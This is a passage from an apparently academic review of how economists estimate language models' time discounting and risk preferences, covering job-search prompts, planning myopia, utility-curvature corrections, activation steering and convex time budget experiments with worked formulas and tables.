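In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper completed in December 2025, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In each run, they fixed the benefit, the mean and standard deviation of the offers, and the chance of dying, then asked the model to accept or reject each wage in a series. They assumed linear utility and no savings, which leaves δ as the only unknown.

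The baseline prompt describes a worker who receives a daily benefit and a daily job offer. It gives the mean and standard deviation of the normally distributed offers, the chance of dying and the current wage. In early tests, many models immediately identified the prompt as McCall's problem, so Cook and colleagues also wrote two disguised versions. In the asset game, the model owns a financial instrument that pays a dividend and receives offers of a different payment per period, until the market collapses. In the market game, it has a good to sell, and the benefit becomes its "reserve price".

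Nearly all the models accepted some offers below the benefit, which no δ can justify. Cook and colleagues therefore allowed for errors. For each run, they used maximum likelihood to estimate a threshold and two acceptance rates, one below the threshold and one above it. Suppose a model accepts one of ten offers below $200 and nine of ten above it. The log-likelihood is −6.5 with a threshold at $200 and −13.9 with a single acceptance rate of 50%.

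A run had to pass three tests before δ was computed. First, the threshold had to fit better than a constant acceptance rate on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. Second, the acceptance rate had to be higher above the threshold than below it. Third, the model had to accept fewer than half of the offers below the threshold and more than half of those above it. Any run that passes the third test also passes the second.

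Some runs that passed still did not yield a δ, often because the threshold was below the benefit. The first two columns of the table give the number of runs at each stage, taken from the sample sizes of the paper's regressions. The other columns give the δ that the regressions imply for each prompt, with the economic parameters at their averages and the benefit below the mean wage.

| Model | Passed | Yielded δ | Job search | Asset game | Market game |
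|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1,080 | 874 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 1,030 | 736 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 1,044 | 626 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 1,029 | 700 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (14B) | 758 | 324 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14B) | 618 | 273 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 226 | 186 | 0.44 | 0.96 | – |
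| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 134 | – | – | – | – |

The paper does not give the total number of runs, but Gemma 3 passed nearly all of its own. If every model faced the same runs, the total was at least 1,080, so the pass rate was at most 70% for Phi 4 Reasoning, 57% for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, 21% for OLMo 2 and 12% for Mistral v0.3. Mistral v0.3 failed mainly by accepting almost everything. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary one, with many more errors on both sides of the threshold.

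Cook and colleagues report average values of δ mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, which they note are below usual human estimates. They consider Gemma 3 fairly close to people on the job-search prompt. But human discount factors are usually annual, and this prompt describes days. At Gemma 3's daily discount factor of 0.82, $100 received in a month would be worth about 23 cents today.

The averages also leave out the runs with no valid δ. A threshold below the benefit looks like extreme impatience, so dropping those runs probably makes the models seem more patient than they were. It may also explain why Mistral Small 3.2 had a reservation wage $11 higher in the market game than in the asset game, but a δ 0.18 lower. With the same economic parameters, a higher reservation wage always implies a higher δ, so the two regressions must use different sets of runs.

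Four of the seven models with a δ were more patient in the job-search version than in the asset game. Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's problem may have raised these models' δ, but acknowledge other explanations. One is the wording of the disguises. A seller's reserve price is usually the lowest price the seller will accept, so a model in the market game may accept any offer above it, which would give the model a δ of zero.

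### Does δ stay fixed?

If δ measures patience, it should not depend on the benefit or the wage distribution. For all seven models, at least one economic parameter shifted the estimate by two standard errors or more. Phi 4's δ fell by 0.21 when the benefit rose by one standard deviation, and rose by 0.19 when the mean wage did. Gemma 3's δ was 0.26 lower when the benefit exceeded the mean wage. These regressions contradict the paper's introduction, which describes the discounting as stable.

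A simple rule could produce some of this variation. In the numerical example, a searcher who accepts any above-average offer has a reservation wage of $200. This implies a δ of 0.85 with a benefit of $100, but 0.51 with a benefit of $180. The searcher never weighs the future, yet the estimated δ falls with the benefit and rises with the mean wage, as it did for all three Phi 4 models. Their thresholds also followed the mean wage much more closely than the benefit, rising by $42 to $48 with a one-standard-deviation increase in the mean wage and by only $4 to $11 with a one-standard-deviation increase in the benefit.

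Rules of thumb may also bias δ upward. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) fitted a life-cycle model of saving and spending to advice from language models, estimating the discount factor and risk aversion together. The estimated annual discount factor was 1.034, which means caring more about next year than about this one. Even so, the advice had retirees spend their savings more slowly than the fitted model did. Cautious financial planning seems a likelier explanation than a preference for later consumption.

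### Impatience or failure to plan

A low reservation wage doesn't by itself show whether a searcher cares little about the future or cares about it but fails to work out what refusing an offer is worth, which requires averaging over offers that have not arrived yet. Rios-Sialer and colleagues draw a related distinction between temporal preference, where the value of an outcome depends on when it occurs, and the time horizon, which limits how far ahead a plan can extend.

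The instructions in this experiment favor the planning explanation. The baseline prompt tells the model, "Your objective is to maximize your lifetime income", and the two disguised versions also ask for the largest total. On the natural reading, a dollar counts equally whenever it arrives, so the correct δ is 1 and only the chance of dying should make the worker accept less. A model with a δ of 0.5 is therefore either not following the instruction or not calculating well. Neither would show that it prefers earlier income when it isn't told what to maximize.

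Cook and colleagues also tried to change δ by adding control vectors to the models' internal activations. They derived one vector from prompts about patience and another from prompts about risk tolerance, because the chance of dying makes waiting risky. The risk vector moved Phi 4's δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not change Gemma 3's. They saw no material difference between the two kinds of vector, so it is unclear from these results whether the models treat the problem as one of patience or of risk.

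Models can plan poorly even when they have no reason to be impatient. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a board game in which players try to place four pieces in a row. They used GPT-5 to extract the moves that other models had considered in their written reasoning, then tested which of those moves predicted the one played. For every model they fitted, a formula that used only the position right after the model's own move predicted better than one that used the whole line of play. When only one formula was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the other 512 times. People playing the same game show the opposite pattern.

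When Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning, the moves again depended mainly on the shallow part of the search. One of their formulas puts a weight between 0 and 1 on deeper positions, which works much like a discount factor. A low weight means that the model looked ahead but didn't act on what it found. It can hardly mean that the model prefers an early win, since the reward for winning is the same whenever it comes.

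### Fitting δ together with decision errors

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues published a model with separate parameters for discounting and short-sighted planning. They applied it to games of one to five rounds in which a language model and a scripted partner each choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the players contribute tokens that benefit both. In the collective-risk game, they contribute to avoid a possible loss, and in the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The language model is given the partner's rule in advance, so wrong guesses about the partner should not affect the estimates.

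The utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. The value of an action a in state s, if the model plans to the end of the game, is

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δ·V(s′)],

where ΔU is the change in utility this round and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next. A second version stops at ΔU. The logistic choice rule turns each set of values into probabilities, with a choice precision κ and a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action. The full formula is

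P(a) = (1−ε)·[(1−ω)·P_full(a) + ω·P_one(a)] + ε/11.

Here ω is the probability of planning only one round ahead, and ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the model picks one of the 11 actions at random. With δ = 0, full planning and one-round planning are identical, so the data can't identify ω. They differ only if δ is above zero and the current choice affects later rounds. If the partner in the public goods game always contributes the same amount, for instance, there is little to plan for.

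Leaving out the planning terms can distort the estimated preferences. For example, suppose that in a two-round public goods game each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the other player, who copies the model's previous move. If the model contributes a token in the first round, it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.9 in the second. A self-interested planner therefore contributes in the first round if δ is above 0.44, whereas one that considers only the current round contributes nothing.

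Suppose a researcher assumes perfect planning with δ = 1 and sees the model contribute nothing in the first round. Contributing would have left both players 0.5 better off per token without changing the gap between them, so no positive weight on either player's payoff can explain the refusal. If contributions also harm the environment in that game, the researcher could attribute the refusal to a preference for protecting the environment when the actual cause was short-sightedness.

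Abels and colleagues ran 500 scenarios per game on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, repeating 100 of them ten times to measure how much the choices varied. They gave the models personas with different priorities, then fitted the formula by Bayesian estimation, with priors that favored full planning and few errors. For comparison, they also fitted preferences under the assumptions of full planning, no discounting, no repetition bias, no lapses and almost perfect precision. This version predicted new choices less well, as measured by both likelihood and accuracy.

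The comparison shows that the errors matter, but not which ones. The reduced version fixes κ at 10,000, which gives nearly any choice other than the best one a probability close to zero. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the poor fit. Abels and colleagues report no comparison that removes only discounting or only one-round planning. They also don't report fitted values of δ or how much the preference weights change without the behavioral terms. They acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision errors.

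In another comparison, they held each persona's preferences at their intended values and refitted only the behavioral terms. Predictions were again worse than with the full model, so the departures from the personas' priorities were not just planning errors or noise. In the last round, there is no future to discount or plan for, yet models without personas still earned more for themselves than their answers to separate one-shot questions about sharing and the environment had predicted. Poor planning alone therefore can't account for the gap between those answers and the models' behavior in the games.

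### Manipulations that separate the two

Increasing the delayed reward can distinguish impatience from short-sighted planning. Suppose giving up $10 now brings a payment two rounds later. A planner with a δ of 0.5 accepts once the payment exceeds $40. A chooser that looks only one round ahead refuses no matter how large the payment is. If a chooser plans fully with δ = 1 in 60% of decisions and looks one round ahead in the rest, it accepts about 60% of the time, whether the payment is $20 or $200.

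Changing the length of a period is another test. In the job-search example, a worker with an annual discount rate of 5% holds out for $257 if offers arrive daily. If offers arrive yearly, with the same amounts and 2% risk of death per period, the reservation wage falls to $228. A searcher following a rule such as "accept anything above average" would give the same answers in both cases.

Researchers can also remove the need to plan by telling the model what waiting is worth. In the example, refusing $200 is equivalent, on average, to receiving $100 today and $220 a day from tomorrow. Researchers can test patience without any search by offering the model a choice between that income stream and $200 a day from today, with the same risk of death. A model whose reservation wage of $200 reflects a δ of 0.85 should be close to indifferent. If it clearly prefers to wait, its low reservation wage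 came from poor planning.

The stated chance of dying enters the formula in the same way as δ, so a planner's reservation wage should fall as the chance rises. In Cook and colleagues' regressions, the reservation wage did not fall significantly for any model, and for OLMo 2 it rose. But this is a weak test of planning, because a very impatient planner would hardly react to the chance of dying. With a δ of 0.5 in the example, raising the daily risk from 1% to 5% lowers the reservation wage by only about $2.

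Models can plan further ahead when they write out their reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested models on finding paths through graphs. Without written steps, fine-tuned open-weight models and GPT-4o could look only four or five steps ahead. Models trained to write out their search and backtrack solved graphs that required 20 steps. If δ rises when a model reasons before answering, poor planning is a plausible explanation for the lower value without reasoning. The rise doesn't prove this, because reasoning can also change preferences. Nor does reasoning always improve planning, as the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 showed in the job-search task.

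## How utility curvature distorts an estimated discount rate

Nearly all the discount rates so far were calculated assuming linear utility, but the lottery studies mostly found positive values of r. If the same curvature applies to delayed payments, the published discount rates are too high, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The correction at the point of indifference

Suppose a chooser with CRRA utility and r below 1 finds x now exactly as good as a larger sum y after t years. Then u(x) = δ^t·u(y). The constant 1/(1−r) cancels from both sides, which leaves x^(1−r) = δ^t·y^(1−r), or

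δ = (x/y)^((1−r)/t).

A researcher who assumes linear utility sets r = 0 and reports δ_L = (x/y)^(1/t). The true discount factor is therefore δ_L to the power 1 − r, and the true log discount rate, −ln δ, is 1 − r times the linear one. For annual rates this means

1 + ρ = (1 + ρ_L)^(1−r).

Someone indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year has a linear rate of 25%, but with r = 0.5 the true rate is only 12%. The later payment is 25% larger but gives only 12% more utility, so even a fairly patient chooser may refuse to wait for it. If utility is convex, meaning that each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, the linear rate is too low. At r = −0.5, the same indifference implies a true rate of 40%.

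The correction works the same way for present bias. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, indifference means (x/y)^(1−r) = βδ^t, while the linear version has x/y = β_L·δ_L^t. Both hold at every delay only if β = β_L^(1−r) and δ = δ_L^(1−r). With r between 0 and 1, the correction moves both parameters toward 1 without crossing it. At r = 0.5, a β of 0.8 becomes 0.89 and a β of 1.05 becomes 1.02. Ignoring this kind of curvature can therefore make present bias look stronger than it is, but it can't make a chooser without present bias appear to have it.

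Hyperbolic rates are harder to correct, because utility curvature changes the shape of the discount curve. If a chooser has a true k of 0.2 a year and r = 0.5, a fit that assumes linear utility would give a k of 0.44 from choices about a one-year wait and 0.80 from choices about a ten-year wait. The same problem affects the k values that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report.

The rule also fails for job search, where a wage affects every later period. In the earlier example, a reservation wage of $200 implied a δ of 0.85 a day. With r = 0.5 and no savings, the same wage implies 0.88, but the rule would give 0.92 (0.85 raised to the power 0.5).

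### Where the formula breaks down

At r = 1, utility is ln x, and the ratio of two logarithms depends on the currency unit. The $80 answer gives a δ of 0.95 with amounts in dollars and 0.98 with the same amounts in cents. Above r = 1, CRRA utilities are negative, so discounting a payment raises its utility by bringing it closer to zero. At r = 2, the formula gives a δ of 1.25 even though the chooser wants a premium for waiting.

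The underlying problem is that the formula treats each payment as all the money the chooser has on that date, and gives the date with no payment a utility of zero, when for r at or above 1 it should be minus infinity. Adding some background spending ω on both dates solves this. Indifference then requires

δ^t = [u(ω+x) − u(ω)] / [u(ω+y) − u(ω)],

which works for any r. With ω = $100 and r = 2, the $80 answer implies a true rate of 12.5%.

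Background spending also shrinks the correction. At r = 0.5, the true rate is 12% with no background spending, 21% with $100 and 24% with $1,000, which is almost the linear rate. Economists have used this argument to defend assuming linear utility for small payments. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, reply that people may not combine the sums in a question with their other wealth, in which case curvature can matter even for small sums. They cite a 1996 study in which Gretchen Chapman measured people's utility for money separately and found much lower discount rates for utility than for dollars.

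Prompts rarely specify what else a language model or its user owns. If the researcher estimated the curvature r from lottery choices without including background wealth ω, they should leave ω out of the discount-rate correction too. Combining that r with a large ω would make the correction too small.

### What happens to GPT-4's rate

Goli and Singh estimated a discount rate between 172% and 195% for GPT-4 when it answered without reasoning first in languages with a weak future tense. The table gives corrected values for a rate near the middle of that interval, the corresponding rate for reasoned answers, and GPT-5's rate from EconEvals, converted to annual compounding. An r of 0.74 is near the top of the range that Song and colleagues found in human samples.

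| Model and task | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tokens, immediate | 183% | 68% | 31% |
| GPT-4, tokens, reasoned | 129% | 51% | 24% |
| GPT-5, EconEvals | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

An r of 0.74 would lower GPT-4's rate to a level unremarkable in a person. But there is little reason to think GPT-4's utility was that curved. Ross and colleagues found the same version of GPT-4 less risk-averse over gains than Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose median exponent corresponds to an r of 0.12. At r = 0.12, GPT-4's rate would still be 150%. However, the lottery prompts Ross and colleagues used stated the expected values, which may have lowered GPT-4's r.

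The corrected figures are also no more precise than the originals. If GPT-4 switches between 100% and 200%, two adjacent rates in its grid, its true rate at r = 0.5 could be anywhere from 41% to 73%.

All of this holds at the point of indifference, and refitting noisy answers with curved utility could give a different rate. It depends on the error model. With CRRA utility, the log-odds of waiting T years at an interest rate of i in Goli and Singh's choice rule become

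κT[(1−r)·ln(1+i) − ln(1+ρ)].

Dividing the linear fit's κ by 1 − r and replacing its ρ with the corrected one leaves the log-odds unchanged, so every r below 1 fits equally well. Under this rule, a refit would return exactly the corrected rates, but choices between dated payments contain no information about r. If the noise applied to differences in utility instead, curvature would change how much each question affects the estimate. The later payments varied widely in size, so the estimate could move noticeably.

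Comparisons with people are more robust than the rates themselves, because a shared r scales every log rate by the same factor. If r is 0.5 for both, GPT-4's 129% for Danish kroner becomes 51% and the Danes' own 28% becomes 13%, so GPT-4 is still far less patient. GPT-4 would need an r of 0.85 to match their 13%. Curvature can explain the whole difference only if GPT-4's utility is much more curved than people's, which the lottery evidence does not suggest.

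Using lotteries to estimate r alongside the discount rate makes the estimated discount rate much lower in people. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) did this with Danish adults in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* and found significantly lower discount rates than earlier studies had.

### Steering toward risk aversion

In July 2025, Leng and Nguyen reported an experiment directly relevant to this bias in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*. They used contrasting prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers to find a direction in several models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A model's position along this "risk axis" predicted its lottery choices. They then shifted the activations slightly along the axis while the model answered other questions. Shifting toward risk aversion raised the implied discount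 rate, and shifting toward risk seeking lowered it.

A change in curvature alone would produce this result if the researchers computed the implied rate with linear utility. Rearranging the correction formula gives

ln(1 + ρ_L) = ln(1 + ρ) / (1 − r).

Suppose a model's true discount rate is 5% regardless of its risk aversion, r. A fit that assumes linear utility would still give an estimate that rises with r, from 4.1% at r = −0.2, where the model is risk-seeking, to 6.3% at r = 0.2 and 13% at r = 0.6.

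Leng and Nguyen take the result to mean that a single internal dimension governs both risk and time preferences. In a talk abstract, *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng (2026) describes it as a coupling between risk and patience that differs from the one in people, among whom more risk-averse individuals tend to be more patient. Neither abstract gives the method for calculating the implied discount rate or mentions a correction for curvature.

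Their reading has support. They changed the activations directly, which is better evidence than a correlation across models. The same intervention only weakly affected how much money a model kept in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum with another, so it probably did not just disrupt the model's answers in general. Curvature also can't explain the human pattern they cite, because it would make risk-averse people look less patient than they are in a linear fit. Any true link between risk aversion and patience would have to be strong enough to outweigh that bias.

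The curvature explanation is consistent with much of this. If utility for money enters both lotteries and dated payments, changing it should affect both kinds of choice, so the risk axis would influence decisions about time. The two explanations differ on whether the weight on future utility changed too. A correlation across people also differs from the effect of an intervention on one model, because people who differ in risk aversion differ in many other ways. The reversal Leng and Nguyen report therefore need not mean that risk and patience are connected differently in models than in people.

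Lottery choices under the same steering would give a numerical test of whether curvature explains the change in the estimated discount rate. If the curvature r estimated from those choices rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that alone should double the log discount rate estimated under linear utility at every delay. A tripling, or a change by different factors at short and long delays, would need another cause.

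Another test, suggested by Frederick and colleagues, removes the effect of curvature by varying the chance of a fixed prize instead of its size. A chooser who finds a 90% chance of $100 today as good as a certain $100 in a year has 0.9·u(100) = δ·u(100), so δ is 0.9 whatever r is. This estimate is wrong if the chooser distorts probabilities. With γ = 0.61, for example, the same answer implies a δ of 0.71. In the steering experiment, though, this error should make a false positive less likely, because greater caution about chances makes the uncertain payment today less attractive and so makes the chooser look more patient. If steering toward risk aversion still lowered δ on these questions, curvature could not be the reason.

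### Steering the time horizon

The formula can also provide evidence against curvature as an explanation. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* describes steering Qwen3-32B along a direction derived from short-term and long-term answers. The researchers measured the ratio of the later payment to the immediate payment when the model was indifferent between them. Without steering, this ratio averaged 2.67 over delays from an hour to ten years. Strong steering toward the short term raised the average to 8.34, and strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random directions of the same size had smaller and inconsistent effects.

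For curvature alone to explain these changes, a model that started at r = 0.5 would have to move to r = 0.77 when steered one way and r = −3.3 when steered the other. At r = −3.3, it would value a 50% chance of $100 at $85. That is hard to believe, so the steering probably changed something besides curvature. According to the paper, the steering direction may also carry features such as urgency and abstraction, since long-term answers tend to be more abstract. The experiment included no lotteries, so it did not test whether attitudes to risk also changed.

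### Doubts about the later payment

A chooser may refuse to wait because the later payment might never arrive. If the chance that a promise survives each year is s, indifference means u(x) = (δs)^t·u(y), and choices between dated payments identify only the product δs. Curvature magnifies the effect of this doubt on a discount rate estimated under linear utility. That rate would be 11% for a chooser with no time preference (δ = 1) and r = 0.5 who believes the promise has a 5% chance of failing each year.

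If people doubt every future payment equally, however distant, their choices look present-biased. Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to remove such doubts. They sent all payments, including same-day ones, to students' campus mailboxes, had the students address the envelopes, and gave them a professor's business card in case a payment went missing. In a survey, 97% of the students said they trusted they would be paid, and Andreoni and Sprenger found no present bias. They suggest that some of the present bias found in earlier studies came from differences in payment risk or in the trouble of collecting the money.

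Certainty can affect choices between payments even when both carry the same stated risk. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which 82% of people preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the immediate one. Halving both chances halves both expected utilities, so no combination of δ and r predicts the change. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found similarly robust violations of discounted expected utility and could account for their data by allowing for a disproportionate preference for certainty.

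GPT-4 discussed risk more in its explanations when the delay was longer, but the interest rate on offer made little difference. Doubt about payment should follow this pattern, because a higher interest rate doesn't make payment more certain. The differences between languages fit less well. Goli and Singh report that risk came up about 20% less in languages with a strong future tense, yet GPT-4's estimated discount rates were higher in those languages. Payment risk is also unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's impatience. Assuming r = 0.5 and a 10% annual chance of non-payment, the 183% figure still implies a discount rate of 51%.

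Changing the payer while keeping the sums and dates fixed would isolate the effect of this doubt. If a model chooses the later payment more often when both payments are already in an insured bank account than when a stranger promises them, the difference comes from payment risk. Repeating the florin experiment would show whether the model gives special weight to payments that are certain.

Payment risk is a further problem for steering experiments, because an intervention meant to change attitudes to risk may also change how likely bad outcomes seem to the model. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the same steering vectors on choices between gambles and on ratings of real-world risks. If steering made a later payment seem less likely to arrive, the model would discount it more steeply even if r and δ stayed the same. Leng and Nguyen could check for this by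 asking the steered model how likely the later payment is to arrive.

### Market interest rates

Someone who can borrow and save freely at 5% should take $106 in a year over $100 now, however impatient they are. If they want money today, they can borrow against the $106 and get more than $100. They should turn down $104 in a year, because they could save the $100 and have $105. Their switching point therefore gives the market rate and doesn't depend on δ or r.

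Correcting for curvature would be a mistake for a chooser who reasons this way. GPT-5's 5% may well be a market rate, and if it is, the 2.5% and 1.3% in the table don't describe any preference.

People often ignore this logic. Frederick and colleagues describe a programme in which departing members of the US military chose between a lump sum and an annuity. The two had the same present value at a discount rate of 17.5%, when the market rate was about 7%. More than half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel still took the lump sum. A language model advising a user was trained on a great deal of financial advice and has no need for cash itself, so it seems more likely to compare the offer with the interest on a savings account.

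A comparison with market returns can't explain GPT-4's estimated discount rate, because in 2023 GPT-4 mostly refused even 100% interest, which no ordinary investment pays. Its explanations discussed investment and opportunity cost, but less as the offered interest rate rose, which is consistent with GPT-4 comparing the offers with returns available elsewhere.

Fish and colleagues also ran a version of their task in which the prompt specified an interest rate and required the model to choose by it. That version tests competence. To test whether a model uses market rates without instructions, a researcher could mention in passing that the user's savings account pays 2% in some prompts and 8% in others. If the fitted rate moves from about 2% to about 8%, the model is comparing returns. If it doesn't move, the model is either using some other benchmark or applying a discount rate of its own.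 Rewards that the user can't sell or borrow against, such as a day off work, would help distinguish these two cases because they have no market rate.

Expected inflation can also raise the fitted discount rate, since $100 in five years will probably buy less than $100 today. With expected inflation of 3% a year, a chooser with linear utility and no time preference would have a fitted rate of 3%. Stating the later payment in today's purchasing power would remove this effect.

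## Measuring risk and time preferences together

Correcting a discount rate for curvature requires a value of r. Taking that value from another study is risky, because estimates for the same language model change with the wording of the prompt and the error model. Experimental economists can measure r and the discount rate in one experiment, either by combining choices between payments on different dates with choices between lotteries, or by letting people divide money between two dates.

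### Paired price lists

In their 2008 study, Andersen and colleagues gave 253 Danish adults two kinds of price list. One followed Holt and Laury's design. The other offered a sum soon or a larger sum later, at an interest rate that rose down the list. They fitted all the answers together, with a log-likelihood of the form

ln L = Σ ln P(lottery choice; r, κ_R) + Σ ln P(dated choice; r, ρ, κ_T).

Each kind of choice has its own precision, but r appears in both sums. Many pairs of r and ρ fit the dated choices about equally well, but one value of r fits the lottery choices best. Given that value, the dated choices determine ρ.

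Estimating all the parameters together also gives a standard error for ρ that includes the uncertainty about r. Someone indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year has a ρ of 11.8% if r is 0.5, but 14.3% if r is 0.4 and 9.3% if r is 0.6. A researcher who estimates r first and then treats it as known leaves this uncertainty out.

The Danes' estimated discount rate was 25.1% a year with linear utility and 10.1% with r estimated at 0.741, according to the figures that Andreoni and Sprenger quote from the study. The simple correction formula would have lowered it further, to 6%, because it leaves out background spending. Andersen and colleagues set this spending at 118 kroner, the average daily consumption in Denmark, rather than estimating it. For someone indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 25.1% more in a year, an r of 0.741 implies a discount rate of 6% with no background spending,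 10.1% with 118 kroner and 15% with 1,000 kroner. The joint estimate therefore depends on the level of background spending that the experimenters chose, and on the assumption that the same utility curve applies to lotteries and dated payments.

### Dividing money between two dates

A price list forces people to take all their money on one date. Someone with curved utility would rather have some on each, and Andreoni and Sprenger designed the convex time budget to allow this. The chooser takes an amount c_t at the sooner date and c_{t+k} at the later one, k periods afterward. Each dollar left for later grows to P dollars, so the two amounts must satisfy

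P·c_t + c_{t+k} = m,

where m is what the whole budget would be worth at the later date.

At the best division, moving one more dollar to the later date makes no difference. The utility lost at the sooner date equals the discounted utility of P extra dollars at the later one. With CRRA utility, an extra dollar on top of x adds x^(−r), which gives

c_t^(−r) = β^(t₀)·δ^k·P·c_{t+k}^(−r).

Here t₀ is 1 if the sooner date is today and 0 otherwise, because β cancels when both payments lie in the future. Collecting the amounts on one side and taking logarithms gives

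ln(c_t/c_{t+k}) = −(1/r)[t₀ ln β + k ln δ + ln P].

This is a linear regression. The coefficient on ln P is −1/r, and dividing the other two coefficients by it gives ln δ and ln β. We can estimate r from how strongly the division responds to the rate of return, so no lotteries are necessary.

Three divisions illustrate how this works. In each row of the table, the chooser has $100 at the sooner date and can leave any part of it for one more year.

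| Sooner date | $100 grows to | Taken sooner | Taken later | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in a month | $110 | $52.38 | $52.38 | δ = 1/1.1 = 0.909 |
| in a month | $150 | $44.65 | $83.02 | r = ln(0.909 × 1.5) / ln(83.02/44.65) = 0.5 |
| today | $110 | $57.59 | $46.65 | β = (46.65/57.59)^0.5 = 0.9 |

The equal division in the first row means the bracket in the equation is zero, so δP = 1 whatever r is. In the second row, a higher return moves money to the later date, making the later amount 86% larger than the sooner one. If r were 2, it would be only 17% larger. The third row repeats the first with an immediate payment, and the extra money taken today measures β.

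Andreoni and Sprenger's 97 students each made 45 such divisions. The sooner payment came the same day, one week later or five weeks later, and the later payment came five, ten or fourteen weeks after the sooner one. The implied interest rates ran from zero to about 1,300% a year. The main estimates were ρ = 30%, r = 0.08 and β = 1.004.

An r of 0.08 implies nearly linear utility and is far below the Danish estimate of 0.741. The populations differed, but the students also completed paired price lists, so the two methods can be compared within the same group. Students who discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, but the curvature estimated from their budgets was unrelated to their lottery choices. The estimated discount rate therefore depends heavily on which task r comes from. With an r of 0.08, the Danes' rate of 25.1% under linear utility would fall only to about 23%.

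### All-or-nothing answers

About 70% of the students' answers put all the money on one date, and 36 of the 97 students never divided their money. The regression can't use these answers directly because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The answers also contradict the model behind the regression. If r is positive and the chooser has no other money, the first dollar on an empty date adds utility at an infinite rate, so the chooser should never leave a date empty.

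Linear utility would explain the all-or-nothing answers, since a chooser with r = 0 puts everything on whichever date has the higher discounted return. Background spending would too, because a student who allocates nothing to a date still has other money to spend then. Andreoni and Sprenger used a Tobit model, which treats an all-or-nothing answer as a limit. If a student leaves everything for later, they assume only that the preferred division was at or beyond that point.

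The estimates of r depend on these decisions. With almost no background spending, r was 0.10 under nonlinear least squares and 0.02 under Tobit. Adding the students' reported spending of $7.05 a day raised the two figures to 0.29 and 0.13. The discount rate was steadier, between 25% and 38% across all versions.

Gerhardt and Suchy (2024), in *Estimating Preference Parameters from Strictly Concave Budget Restrictions*, list published studies that used convex time budgets. Where the share of all-or-nothing answers is known, it ranges from 23% to 88% and is well above 40% in most studies. Such an answer carries no more information than a choice on a price list. It also can't distinguish linear from convex utility, because both lead to allocating the whole budget to one date.

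They address this by making the rate of return fall as the chooser moves more money to one date. Suppose the first $10 left for a year earns 50%, the next $10 earns 40%, and so on. A chooser with linear utility and a ρ of 25% then leaves $30 and takes the rest now. In Gerhardt and Suchy's experiments, these budgets reduced all-or-nothing answers by 63% for choices about risk and by 87% for choices about time. They also identified about 9% of the participants in the risk experiment as risk-loving, which straight budgets could not have done.

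### Budget tasks for GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo budget tasks and told it to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at stated exchange rates. In the risk tasks, the goods were two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. In the time tasks, they were money today and money in a month. A third set of tasks used money for oneself and money for another person, and a fourth used meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 tasks with randomly drawn exchange rates, and the researchers made 100 runs of each set at a temperature of zero. They also gave the same tasks to a sample of Americans.

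The first check was whether any utility function could explain the answers. Suppose the model picks bundle X when it could have afforded Y. If it later picks Y when X would have cost strictly less, no increasing utility function fits both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such conflicts, including those that run through a chain of choices. The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the conflicts are. A score of 1 normally means there are none, and 0.95 means they disappear if the researcher ignores savings of up to 5% of the budget. The test needs budget lines that cross, and Andreoni and Sprenger's did not.

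GPT-3.5 had no conflicts in 95 of its 100 runs for risk and in 89 for time. Its average score was at least 0.997 in all four sets, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who answered at random had at least one conflict.

Chen and colleagues then fitted a curvature parameter and a weight on the first good, which is the better-paying outcome in choices about risk and today's payment in choices about time. The table reports the curvature parameter converted to r.

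| Task | Weight, GPT-3.5 | r, GPT-3.5 | Weight, people | r, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.512 | 0.618 | 0.665 |
| Today or in a month | 0.504 | 0.534 | 0.513 | 0.019 |
| Self or other | 0.512 | 0.480 | 0.735 | 0.670 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.583 | 0.614 |

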